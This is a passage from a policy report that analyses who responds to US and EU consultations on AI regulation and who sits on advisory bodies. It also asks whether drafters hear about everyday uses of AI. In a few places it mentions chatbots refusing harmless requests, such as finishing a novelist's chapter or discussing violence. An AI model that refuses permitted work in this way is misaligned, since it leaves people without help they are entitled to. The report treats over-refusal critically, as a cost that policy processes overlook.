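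That is a fair description, but the scale measures how far officials share control, not how much they learn about uses. An agency that only consults might hear about a hundred uses of open-weight models, while one that collaborates with a few partners might hear about three. NTIA also could not have reached the top of the scale, because the President had ordered a report with recommendations for himself. For the question of missing uses, her findings about who wrote and what NTIA did with the letters matter more than the level she assigned.

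### Did NTIA ignore the comments?

NTIA's final report on open-weight models, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), cites about 50 commenters by name in its endnotes, many of them several times and often with long quotations. NTIA describes its findings as "based in large part on this feedback", meaning the 332 comments and its other outreach. The endnotes support that description rather than Aaronson's complaint that the report barely referred to the comments.

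Some of the notes record disagreement. One quotes three answers to NTIA's question about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta said that nobody could give a general estimate. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had asked the agency to protect open models, praised the report as "informed by a diversity of stakeholders" through the open comment process. Public Knowledge had reason to be pleased, since NTIA recommended no restrictions for now and cited the group's letter several times, but it was right that NTIA had read the comments.

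Nearly all of the 50 or so commenters cited in NTIA's endnotes are organisations, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mozilla, the RAND Corporation and the American Civil Liberties Union. The rest are four named individuals and a named group of researchers. Given Aaronson's counts of who wrote, NTIA cited more than half of the organisations but only about 2% of the individuals.

NTIA's report states that "public commenters generally agreed" that it should look at marginal risk, the extra risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or with existing tools such as search engines. The note behind that sentence cites 17 letters, all from companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, working groups and researchers, and none from an unaffiliated member of the public. Those 17 commenters may well have been right, and most individuals probably had no view on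 the concept, but they were only about a twentieth of the people and organisations who wrote.

Judging from the notes, officials seem to have sometimes learned about uses from sources other than participants. Artists wrote to the docket, some of them anonymously, but on generative AI for creative workers NTIA cited an article from MIT's business school. This is a small example, and the article may have been the better source, but it counts against the premise that drafters learn about uses largely from participants, at least where the participants are individuals.

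Aaronson is right that NTIA published neither a summary of the responses nor an account of which comments had changed its views. She is also right, in effect, about individuals, who received almost no visible attention, but she is wrong about organisations. Staff may have read every individual's letter and found nothing they wanted to quote, but someone who had written about their own use of a model would have had no way of knowing that.

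NTIA drew heavily on letters from organisations, so an organisation that did not write may have lost a real chance to tell the drafters about a use of AI. This evidence suggests that one more anonymous letter would probably have gone uncited. Communities without an organisation were therefore at a disadvantage even when their members wrote in.

### NIST and the White House

NIST's inquiries are more technical than NTIA's and are aimed mostly at people who build or test AI. When NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, it said it had received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations. That total is not comparable with NTIA's 1,447 letters, because NIST was describing organisations and most of the letters came from individuals. But more than 240 organisations is a large response compared with the 186 in NTIA's accountability docket.

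In December 2023 NIST requested information to help it carry out the executive order that also led to NTIA's open-weight inquiry. It asked about managing the risks of generative AI, testing AI systems, and detecting or labelling synthetic content. In 2024 it took comments on drafts of AI 600-1, which applies the Risk Management Framework to generative AI, and AI 800-1, which concerns the misuse of "dual-use foundation models". In the order, that term means large, general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health.

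NIST released the AI 800-1 draft on 26 July 2024. According to TechFreedom (2024), a technology-policy think tank that commented on the draft, NIST meant it to help software developers and focused on the "initial developers" of models. Most people who adapt a model, offer it to others or use it are not initial developers. They could still respond to NIST's question about how the guidance could better reflect the way misuse risks vary with deployment, including how a developer releases a model. But a user had to present her experience as a point about misuse, even if her concern was that precautions against misuse would block something harmless.

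TechFreedom also had the advantage of being able to cite NTIA's open-weight report in its comments, since the report came out four days after NIST issued the draft. The two agencies don't have to read each other's dockets, but an organisation that follows several agencies can carry evidence from one to another. Most individuals who wrote to NTIA about open models in March 2024 probably didn't know that NIST was asking related questions that summer. NIST's 2026 request on AI agents addressed an even narrower audience.

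The White House drew the largest response, receiving more than 10,000 comments when its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked in early 2025 what a national AI Action Plan should include. That is about seven times NTIA's total for 2023 and thirty times its total for 2024. More comments do not necessarily mean a wider range of commenters, though. If as many organisations had written as in 2023, they would have made up about 2% of the comments, and businesses less than 1%, even though businesses had commented just as much.

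### What a headcount misses

Three counts of the comments in NTIA's 2024 docket gave totals of 326, 332 and 362, a spread of about a tenth. That difference is harmless for most purposes, but organised campaigns can distort a count much more. If an advocacy group had persuaded 500 supporters to send NTIA the same letter, individuals' share of the docket would have risen from 74% to 90% and business's share would have fallen from 12% to 5%, although officials would have had only one new letter to read. The share of organisations that were businesses would have stayed at 48%, so it is often the more useful figure when campaigns are likely.

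The way agencies post comments can make this worse. One agency might publish every copy of a form letter while another might publish one copy and note how many it received, so a researcher who counts files would get very different totals. Aaronson cites a 2019 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The study found that selected agencies did not clearly explain how they post comments and identity information, so readers could reach wrong conclusions about who commented and how many individuals did.

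Some people file their employer's comment under their own name. Imbue tried to identify these comments and move them to the right category, and NTIA made a similar distinction, but neither could be sure of catching them all. Missing a few could change whether businesses appear to be a majority of the organisations that commented. If ten of the 241 individuals in the 2024 docket were really writing for companies, the individuals' share would fall only from 74% to 71%, but business's share of organisations would rise from 48% to 54%.

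Anonymity makes such errors harder to find. In the 2024 docket, 81 individuals withheld their names. Aaronson called this an extremely large proportion, because most people had identified themselves in the earlier consultations she had studied. At least one of the 81 mentioned working for an AI company, but a reader cannot tell whether that person wrote as a private enthusiast or on the company's behalf. Many of the anonymous writers strongly supported open-source systems.

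Joint letters cause the opposite error. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights sent NTIA one comment, so three organisations appear as one. The Open Source Initiative, by contrast, joined a letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology and then sent its own. Small groups with little time benefit most from signing joint letters, so a tally of letters tends to undercount them.

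All these problems concern the type of author. A more basic problem in finding out which uses were represented is that a docket has no field for commenters to state their use of AI, and neither Imbue nor Aaronson added one. The uses that do appear in NTIA's endnotes are often broad sectors. One commenter, Phase 2, expected open models to bring competition to "healthcare, education, and marketing". The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote that tens or hundreds of thousands of businesses were adapting open models to their own use cases, but that statement does not describe any of them. Engine, a non-profit that speaks for start-ups, argued that regulation should depend on how people use AI and not on whether a model is open or closed. To follow this advice, an agency would need a far better record of uses than its docket provides.

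Keyword searches help when commenters use the words the researcher thinks of. A policy analyst might write about "over-refusal" where a novelist complains that the program won't finish her chapter. Sampling is less reliable. If five of the 1,262 individuals in the 2023 docket had described the same use, a random sample of 100 individuals' letters would miss all five about two times in three. To find rare uses, somebody has to go through the whole docket with those uses in mind. NTIA reports that an employee read every comment in 2023, so its staff may know more about what people do with AI than the agency has published.

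## Who answers EU consultations on AI

The European Commission asks respondents to classify themselves and sometimes publishes the totals. This saves researchers much of the sorting they have to do letter by letter for comments to NTIA. But every respondent has to fit one of the Commission's categories, and "company" covers both Microsoft and a firm of two people.

### The White Paper and the draft Act

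The AI Act grew out of a White Paper, a document in which the European Commission sets out options before it proposes a law. The Commission consulted the public on the White Paper from 19 February to 14 June 2020. According to its *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), it received 1,215 contributions through an online survey, 84% of them from EU member states, and slightly more than 400 position papers.

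In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), the political scientists Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith used the survey to find out what different kinds of organisation wanted from the law. They started with 1,216 contributions and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the remaining 505, companies and business associations sent 201 (40%), NGOs and consumer groups 109, academic bodies 85, and others, including trade unions and public authorities, 110. About a quarter of the 505 gave an address in Belgium, where many organisations keep an office for lobbying the EU.

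Respondents rated the importance of six concerns about AI and six possible legal requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each respondent's ratings and compared the groups. On concerns, businesses averaged 3.92, academic bodies 4.39 and NGOs 4.60. On legal requirements, the averages were 4.18, 4.54 and 4.72. Every group wanted regulation, but businesses wanted somewhat less, especially in countries with a strong commercial AI sector.

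With differences this small, the mix of respondents hardly affects the averages. If business had sent 60% of the 505 responses instead of 40%, average concern would have fallen by only about 0.12 points. The mix mattered far more when the Commission asked about a particular use, remote biometric identification, which picks people out of a crowd by their face, gait or voice. Among citizens, 55% wanted to ban it in public spaces, compared with 29% of civil society organisations, 15% of academic respondents and 4% of businesses.

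Overall, 28% of those who answered the question on a ban supported one, which is unlikely unless about a third of them were citizens. Many of the 460 unidentified respondents were therefore probably private individuals, and Tallberg and colleagues' count of 132 understates the public's share.

Grouping all businesses together also obscures a disagreement between smaller and larger firms. Among small and medium-sized firms, 41% saw a need for new AI legislation, close to the 46% in civil society, but only 11% of large companies did. A trade association that followed its biggest members on this question would have represented its smaller ones badly.

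The questionnaire invited people to rate concerns. Thales, a French aerospace group, wrote that the consultation emphasised concerns more than opportunities and asked for examples of beneficial uses. According to the Commission's report, many respondents did mention benefits in their free-text answers. The report's summary of citizens' contributions covers jobs, manipulation, discrimination, transparency and the power of technology companies. Imbue found similar fears among individuals in the American accountability docket. The Commission's summary, again, contains almost nothing about tools that people already used and wanted to keep.

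After the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it took feedback on the draft. Tallberg and colleagues note that the later consultations drew fewer submissions than the White Paper and dealt more narrowly with specific proposals. Companies also lobbied outside the consultations, so the drop doesn't show that they had lost interest. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, describes intense lobbying that included private meetings in which Google called itself an "AI first company". The lobbying intensified when legislators considered bringing general-purpose AI into the Act. Citizens who missed the feedback period had no equivalent access to policymakers.

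### Eighty-eight questions about definitions

Researchers disagree about how far business dominates EU consultations. Some studies cited by Tallberg and colleagues credit the Commission with reducing the bias, while others find that business is most over-represented on technical subjects that attract little public interest. The AI Office's 2024 consultation on the definition of an AI system and the practices the Act prohibits was very technical. Respondents had to rate, for example, how much the phrase "for explicit or implicit objectives" needed clarification.

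*Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines on the Application of the Definition* (2025) is the copy of the consultation form that the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law filled in. The form's introduction lists providers and deployers first among the intended respondents. Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses one, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A blind person who uses a photo-describing app at home is therefore neither a provider nor a deployer.

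The Commission hired CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, to analyse the answers, and the EU's Publications Office issued the result. CEPS's *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025) gives percentages that fit a total of 383 respondents:

| Category the respondent chose | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Other industry organisation, or acting for one | 20.9% | 80 |
| Provider of an AI system | 15.1% | 58 |
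| Civil society organisation | 14.1% | 54 |
| Others | 13.3% | 51 |
| Deployer of an AI system | 11.2% | 43 |
| Academia | 10.7% | 41 |
| Public authority | 8.09% | 31 |
| Citizen | 5.74% | 22 |

Industry organisations, providers and deployers together made up 47.2% of respondents. CEPS calls the result "significantly skewed" and warns that the consultation may not fully represent the people whom AI affects most, a frank assessment given who paid for the study. How skewed the result looks depends partly on the benchmark. Without the 22 citizens, the three business-related groups made up about half of the respondents, close to business's share of the organisations that wrote to NTIA. The main difference is that few individuals responded to the EU consultation, while individuals sent most of the comments in the American dockets.

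The count of citizens understates how many people answered for themselves. Just under 20% of respondents, or roughly 70 people, said they were answering in a personal capacity. If only 22 people called themselves citizens, most of those 70 must have chosen another label, such as academia or provider. Someone who teaches law and dictates all her letters to a speech-recognition program would probably have ticked "academia", and the table would not show her use of speech recognition.

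CEPS also reports where respondents worked. Information technology had the largest share (15.4%), followed by the public sector (8.18%), banking and finance (7.93%) and healthcare (7.19%). Manufacturing had 4.96%, transport 3.22% and retail 2.48%, and CEPS considers these sectors under-represented relative to their weight in the economy. A respondent's sector is a poor guide to how it uses AI. One bank may use AI to score loan applicants and another to translate emails, and the Act treats those two uses differently.

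Of the respondents, 24.3% described their organisations as large, 20.6% as small and 10.7% as medium-sized, while the rest chose "not applicable" or "other". Small and medium-sized organisations together outnumbered large ones, which is better than the complaint about industry bias might suggest, and small firms' worries about the cost of compliance appear in the first pages of the study. But 18.36% of respondents were answering on behalf of several organisations, so a trade association may have represented hundreds of companies in one response.

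Seventy-two respondents came from Germany, 58 from Belgium, 39 from France and 25 from the United States. None came from Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania or Malta.

#### Where a use could have appeared

The first 21 questions on the form were about respondents' identity. One asked for a brief description of what they or their organisation did, which was a deployment community's best chance to describe itself. CEPS summarised the answers in three paragraphs about technology, finance, health, public policy and research, and named a few respondents, including Microsoft and the biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security.

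Respondents who did not fit the categories for stakeholder or sector could describe themselves in a text box. About 22% of respondents (more than 80) wrote something in each case. CEPS decided that these notes added nothing of substance to its analysis and left them out. The notes may well have been routine, since people use such boxes to type "trade union" or "law firm". But an unusual community would have had to describe itself there, and the published study does not show whether one did.

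Later questions asked for examples of AI systems. About 26% of respondents said they knew of one that met every condition of the ban on harmful manipulation, and they described deepfakes used in scams and social media algorithms that exploit cognitive biases. Another question asked for systems whose status under the ban was unclear, and 24% gave examples, including software that infers customers' emotions for marketing and systems that sort radiology cases by urgency. Around 40% skipped each question.

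The question about unclear cases gave users of a lawful tool a rare chance to warn drafters that a ban might cover it. Elsewhere in the form, many respondents similarly argued that ordinary advertising techniques should stay lawful unless they cause significant harm, and others argued that tax calculators, spreadsheet macros and simple statistical models should not count as AI. CEPS recorded these objections prominently.

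The examples in the CEPS study show that EU officials do hear about the burdens of an over-broad rule when the people who would bear them answer the questionnaire, as advertisers and software companies did. The study does not link the examples to categories of respondent, so it is unclear whether any of the 22 citizens described a use, or whether companies described uses on their customers' behalf.

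Privacy concerns may have kept some people from responding. The form asked for a name and email address, and individuals could choose to have their details published or to appear anonymously. Of all respondents, 24% agreed to publication and 21.3% preferred anonymity. An organisation could withhold the name of the person who filled in the form but not its own, a serious drawback for a group whose members work in a stigmatised trade.

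The Commission issued its guidelines on prohibited practices in February 2025, but IDPC's *European Commission releases analysis of stakeholder feedback on AI definitions* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, announced the CEPS study only on 14 May. Officials may have seen the analysis earlier, but outsiders who thought the respondents were unrepresentative could only point this out after the guidelines were published.

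### Writing the GPAI Code of Practice

The AI Office used a more elaborate method for the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a consultation on general-purpose AI received more than 430 responses, and a call on 30 July 2024 invited people to help draft the Code. Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening plenary on 30 September. Thirteen independent experts chaired or vice-chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts.

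Participants had two weeks to send written comments. The second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the groups met to discuss it in the week of 13 January, so much of the reading time fell over Christmas. A third draft followed on 11 March 2025. The Commission had planned to finish by May but published the final version on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's rules for these models took effect.

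Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, considers the Code's drafting process a promising alternative to traditional standards bodies, which allow little public input and may charge fees that small groups can't afford. The brief also warns that consulting many people can become tokenism. Prović works for the AI Office, but the comparison with standards bodies is fair, because a writers' association that could never have placed an expert on a standards committee could join the Code's working groups.

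#### The dispute over access

Model providers attended the working groups with the other participants and also had separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, argued that these workshops gave large technology companies a structural advantage. The invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half of the total.

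According to the investigation, the remaining 350 or so organisations could submit questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and vote for the ones they liked. The AI Office normally considered the top ten, though unnamed participants claimed that it sometimes avoided controversial questions. There was no chat, and nobody could unmute themselves to reply. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said participants could only react to speakers with emojis.

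Small organisations had further problems. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Some deadlines for requesting a speaking slot passed before participants had received the document under discussion. Many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process. Some groups, including Reporters Without Borders, walked out.

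Google also complained, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the number of organisations, since the thirty or so companies invited to the workshops made up less than a tenth of the nearly 400 organisations. But the campaigners were counting opportunities to talk to the people writing the text, and the companies had far more of these.

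The Commission said it held the separate workshops because model providers were "the main addressees of the Code". They would have to follow it, so the chairs needed to know whether the proposed measures would work. Article 56 of the Act also gives providers a more direct role than civil society. The Commission's argument is reasonable, because a rule protects no one if companies cannot carry it out, and the engineers who train a model know things about it that a human rights lawyer does not.

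The reason supports private sessions on whether a test is technically feasible much better than private sessions on which harms a company should have to look for, where providers have an obvious interest in a short list. The campaigners say that lobbying did shorten the Code's list of systemic risks. The reason also doesn't explain why civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, officials told participants that only minor changes were still possible.

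*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denying any "structural favouring" and insisting that participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description, in which providers had workshops "in addition to" the plenary. The Commission also promised to keep those discussions transparent, but participants told the campaigners that they never received the minutes.

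Corporate Europe Observatory exists to expose corporate lobbying and relied partly on anonymous insiders, so its account needs checking against others. Its description of the meetings agrees with that of MediaLaws. Some of the other support is less independent. The European Writers' Council took part in the process, but its *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) repeats the Observatory's findings. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) adds the complaint that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting was ending. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the Code, and cites Nemitz and Oueslati on the subject.

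The evidence for unequal access is good, since the Commission's own web page confirms the main fact. This evidence does not show how much the companies gained from that access, because they could also exert influence through lobbyists, national governments and the threat of refusing to sign.

#### Who summarised the comments

The process had about 1,000 participants, so somebody had to condense what they wrote. The AI Office hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and CEPS to support the process. People who had dealt with these organisations told Corporate Europe Observatory that they prepared meetings, collected questions, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Whoever does that work has some control over which uses of AI the drafters learn about.

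The campaigners objected that all three contractors had ties to model providers. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several large technology companies, and CEPS had Google, Meta, Microsoft and others as paying corporate members. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the two groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but might compromise the contractors.

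No one has shown that a summary was biased. CEPS frankly criticised industry over-representation in the other consultation, which is slight evidence in CEPS's favour but doesn't show how the contractors handled comments on the Code. *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, a later article in The Brussels Times, listed three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration, concerning the making of AI standards, experts' use of AI when they assess funding bids, and gaps between the Act and a related code. None of the three concerned the consultants' contract.

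#### Users in the drafting of the Code

The Commission's list of participants includes model providers, "downstream" providers who build products on other companies' models, industry organisations, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts, but has no category for people who use the models. Some users certainly took part under other headings, and downstream providers probably knew a good deal about their customers, but those providers also had their own business interests to defend.

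A community can take part in a consultation over one interest while its other interests go unrepresented. The European Writers' Council took part because companies had trained models on its members' books without permission. Copyright gave writers a reason to organise and a recognised place in the process as rightsholders. Some novelists also use chatbots to check a plot or draft a difficult scene, and a model that refuses to discuss violence may be useless to them. No comparable organisation had formed around this use, so writers' presence in the working groups is little evidence that anyone described it.

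### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's longest set of duties applies to high-risk systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. From 6 June to 18 July 2025 the Commission consulted on how to classify these systems, and asked whether that list or the list of prohibited practices needed changing. *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) is the form that the digital-rights group Homo Digitalis completed on the closing day. The form again invited providers and deployers first, but also allowed others to answer.

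The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) lists 547 responses, 409 of them from people representing an organisation. Of these 409, 150 came from companies, 93 from associations, 81 from "other" organisations, 56 from civil society, 11 from research institutes, seven from universities, six from think tanks and five from consumer organisations. Companies were 37% of the organisations. If all 93 associations spoke for businesses, business's share was 59%, but the report doesn't give the number that did.

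The other 138 respondents, a quarter of the total, answered as individuals, a larger share than in 2024. Most of them were professionals: 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems, 28 academics and 13 deployers. Another 14 chose "other", and the remaining 14 had links to bodies such as civil society groups or supervisory authorities. So at most the 14 who chose "other", about 2.6% of all 547 respondents, had no professional or organisational label. Some of them may have been ordinary users of AI, and a few of the experts may have written about their private use of it.

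The Commission reported that a significant number of respondents considered the list of prohibitions sufficient, but according to a footnote, this group includes people who did not comment on the question. It did the same for the high-risk list. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed extra prohibitions and around 20% proposed changes to the high-risk list. The report does not show how many of the others approved of the lists, and some probably responded because they were interested in a different question.

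Respondents did raise some very specific uses. The report mentions software for screening tenants, AI in debt collection, and certain systems used in livestock farming, which the Commission thought did not pose a comparable risk. Someone raising livestock farming was enough for officials to consider it and give a reason for their view, and a randomly chosen panel would probably not have mentioned it.

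Respondents repeatedly raised AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners. They worried about manipulation and harm to mental health, and the Commission promised to monitor these chatbots. Its account of the consultation covers these dangers but mentions nobody who finds such a chatbot helpful. The Commission had asked whether to add uses to a list of risks, which would have produced a one-sided answer even if thousands of satisfied users had replied. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that drafters hear about the harms of a use and not its benefits.

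The Commission also searched a database of AI incidents that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compiles largely from news reports. It found 3,791 incidents between January 2024 and May 2025. Officials can therefore learn of harms through the press even if no victim fills in a questionnaire, but no such database exists for uses that work well.

In the autumn of 2025 the Commission consulted separately on the Act's transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking generated images. Those duties affect many people who make synthetic pictures for fun or for a living. To respond, they would have had to realise that a consultation about "transparency" concerned them.

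On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that included the amendments to the AI Act adopted in July 2026. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the proposals with the positions of large technology companies and their associations to show how far the industry had influenced them. This comparison can show that the companies got things they had asked for, but it is weaker evidence that they got them because they asked. A European Commission progress report covering January to July 2025 shows that simplifying the digital rules was already official policy before the proposal appeared.

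## Who sits on advisory bodies and standards committees

Officials choose the members of advisory bodies, and national standards organisations choose the experts on standards committees. A community with no member on these bodies has to rely on another member knowing how it uses AI.

### The Advisory Forum

The European Commission named the first members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It chose 174 from more than 700 applicants. Five bodies also have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights (FRA) and cybersecurity (ENISA), and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. FRA (2026) describes the 174 as the non-permanent members, which brings the total to 179.

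*The Advisory Forum* (2026), on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small and large firms. The article does not list people who use AI among the stakeholders. Forum members need recognised expertise in AI and are unpaid, according to *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum*, CADE's notice for civil society groups.

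These conditions favour organisations that already have someone working on AI policy, though that person need not be an engineer. ERGO Network's *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) introduces the representative of this network of Roma organisations, Ana Rozanova, as its communications and campaigns manager and "AI focal point". The network is the only Roma civil society organisation in the Forum, and it plans to raise discrimination by automated systems in public services, employment and policing. A hobby group whose members use AI every day but have never written about regulation would struggle to show a comparable record.

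The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which also has a seat, doubts that the membership is balanced. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), it counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits and concludes that only a fifth of the seats go to groups working for rights and the public interest. This count doesn't settle whether the Commission met the legal test, because universities and public research centres are non-commercial too. An equal split would need 87 non-commercial members, so 51 would have to come from bodies other than the 36. Some of the 36 may also speak for business, since a trade association can register as a non-profit.

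The Commission lists the full membership in its Register of Commission Expert Groups. Ten members have become known through announcements and news reports:

- **Civil society and think tanks:** ERGO Network, ECNL, the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office, ALLAI (2026), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, and Open Future (2026), a think tank that works on open access to knowledge and technology.
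- **Business:** Starkdata, a Portuguese data-analytics company, Eurosmart, an association of digital-security companies, and the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence.
- **Research:** the Spanish research centre TECNALIA, and a professor named in Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026).

Of the ten, Open Future comes closest to representing small open-source developers. It may understand their problems well, but volunteers who publish models did not choose it to speak for them. None of the ten is a disability organisation or represents people who make or use adult content. But ten members out of 174 are weak evidence about the rest. If three disability organisations had seats, a random sample of ten members would include none of them about 84% of the time.

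Members do not always agree about whom they represent. In *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu*, an article on a Czech technology site, Brejlová presents Lukáš Benzl, the Czech association's chair, as representing his country. Under Article 67, however, he is a stakeholder with expertise in AI, and the member states have a separate body, the AI Board. A Czech user of an AI tool might reasonably think she now has a representative in Brussels, although Benzl has no duty to consult her.

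At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, Starkdata's chief operating officer, represents commercial ones. Neither side can hold the chair alone, but the arrangement also sorts every member into one of two groups. A disabled person who depends on a company's app and wants it to be both cheap and safe has interests in both.

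The AI Office suggested subjects for advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. Members of the companions group could describe people who find these chatbots helpful, which the Commission's account of its 2025 consultation had not done, but whether anyone did depends on who was in the group. The Forum can also set up sub-groups, but it gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, so a member with an unusual use case may wait a long time for a relevant subject. Speaking time is also short, since a meeting would last nearly six hours if all 174 members spoke for two minutes each.

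### Nine months without a forum

Applications closed on 14 September 2025, but the Forum did not meet until 19 June 2026. ECNL complains that the Forum therefore missed the work done in the first half of 2026 on the AI Omnibus and on the guidelines for prohibited practices and high-risk systems. The Omnibus became law in July, almost certainly too soon after the first meeting for the Forum to influence it.

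The delay also weakened the Forum's role in standards. The Commission has to consult the Forum, among others, when it prepares a standardisation request, which sets out the standards it wants the standards organisations to write. It issued its request on AI in 2023 and amended it in 2025, before the Forum had any members. The Forum can still advise on later requests, but the current drafts are based on the one prepared without it.

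In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individual researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to ask when the Commission would finish selecting the Forum's members and how it was choosing them (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). They said several earlier requests had not produced enough information. They argued that without the Forum, discussion took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, and outsiders needed "established networks, institutional knowledge, and proximity to Brussels-based processes" to contribute. They added that unpredictable timing made it hard for poorly funded groups to keep staff available.

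Three of the 30 signatories were disability organisations: the European Disability Forum, the European Council of Autistic People and the Swedish Disability Rights Federation. None of the 30 mainly represents open-source developers or people who work with adult content. This suggests that disability groups were already following the procedure closely, which takes staff and contacts that the other two communities mostly lack.

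ECNL, which coordinated the letter, also objected in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026) that officials had discussed the Omnibus changes in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry, without robustly consulting civil society. If so, the delay not only postponed advice but also meant that some companies discussed the changes with officials while the body intended to balance them had no members.

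However, the letter welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations with public-interest groups. Organisations with policy staff could also still write to legislators, as AlgorithmWatch did about the ban on intimate deepfakes. The delay probably harmed these groups less than it harmed people who had no other way to reach officials. But those people were also the least likely to win a seat, so an earlier start would have helped them only if other members had raised their concerns.

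The Commission does not seem to have published a reply. It announced the 174 members about five weeks later, but probably not because of the letter, since officials must already have done much of the work of choosing them from 700 applicants. The Forum had no rules of procedure until November, 14 months after applications closed.

### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the AI Act's Scientific Panel on the same day as the Forum. Its 60 members advise the AI Office and national authorities, chiefly on general-purpose models, including how to classify and test them. They can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel discussed incidents in which people lost control of models, and whether AI might come to improve itself repeatedly.

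Panel members speak only for themselves. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) required them to serve in a personal capacity, barred them from delegating their work, and asked them to declare any interest, including those of close family, that might compromise their independence. A panel member who pressed an employer's case would be breaking the rules, though doing so is part of a Forum member's job. Because panel members do not represent any group, it makes little sense to complain that none of them represents novelists or blind people.

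It is fairer to question the panel's expertise, since members can raise only what they know about. Most members work in academia, and the European Commission lists their fields as including model evaluation, risk assessment, misuse, cyberattacks and the measurement of computing power. These fields are useful for judging whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, but they give no particular insight into what people lose when a model refuses a harmless request. Some members may know a lot about that anyway, and the AI Office can ask the Forum about it.

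The panel's selection shows that officials can correct some gaps in representation when they decide to. The Commission allowed no more than three nationals of any country and gave preference to the under-represented gender among equally qualified candidates. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Malta, which supplied no respondents to the 2024 consultation on definitions and prohibited practices, all have nationals on the panel. Officials could correct for nationality because they had a list of countries and could check applicants' passports, but they have no comparable list of the ways people use AI.

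### The American consortium and committee

NIST's closest equivalent to the Forum began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. NIST invited organisations to apply in November 2023, and the consortium started in February 2024 with more than 200 members. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, along with universities, non-profits, the technology institute of the trade-union federation AFL-CIO, and Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. The members were to help NIST develop guidance on subjects such as testing models and labelling synthetic content.

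To join, an organisation had to write to NIST describing what it could contribute, such as technical expertise, data, models or products, and then sign a cooperative research agreement. Under such an agreement, US law lets a federal laboratory share staff and facilities with its partners but not pay them. These terms suited a body meant to do technical work, but were much less suited to a community that would mainly have contributed an account of its own daily use of AI. Its members would have had to present that account as expertise and pay for their own time. Hugging Face's membership gave open-source developers a knowledgeable proxy, though one with its own commercial interests.

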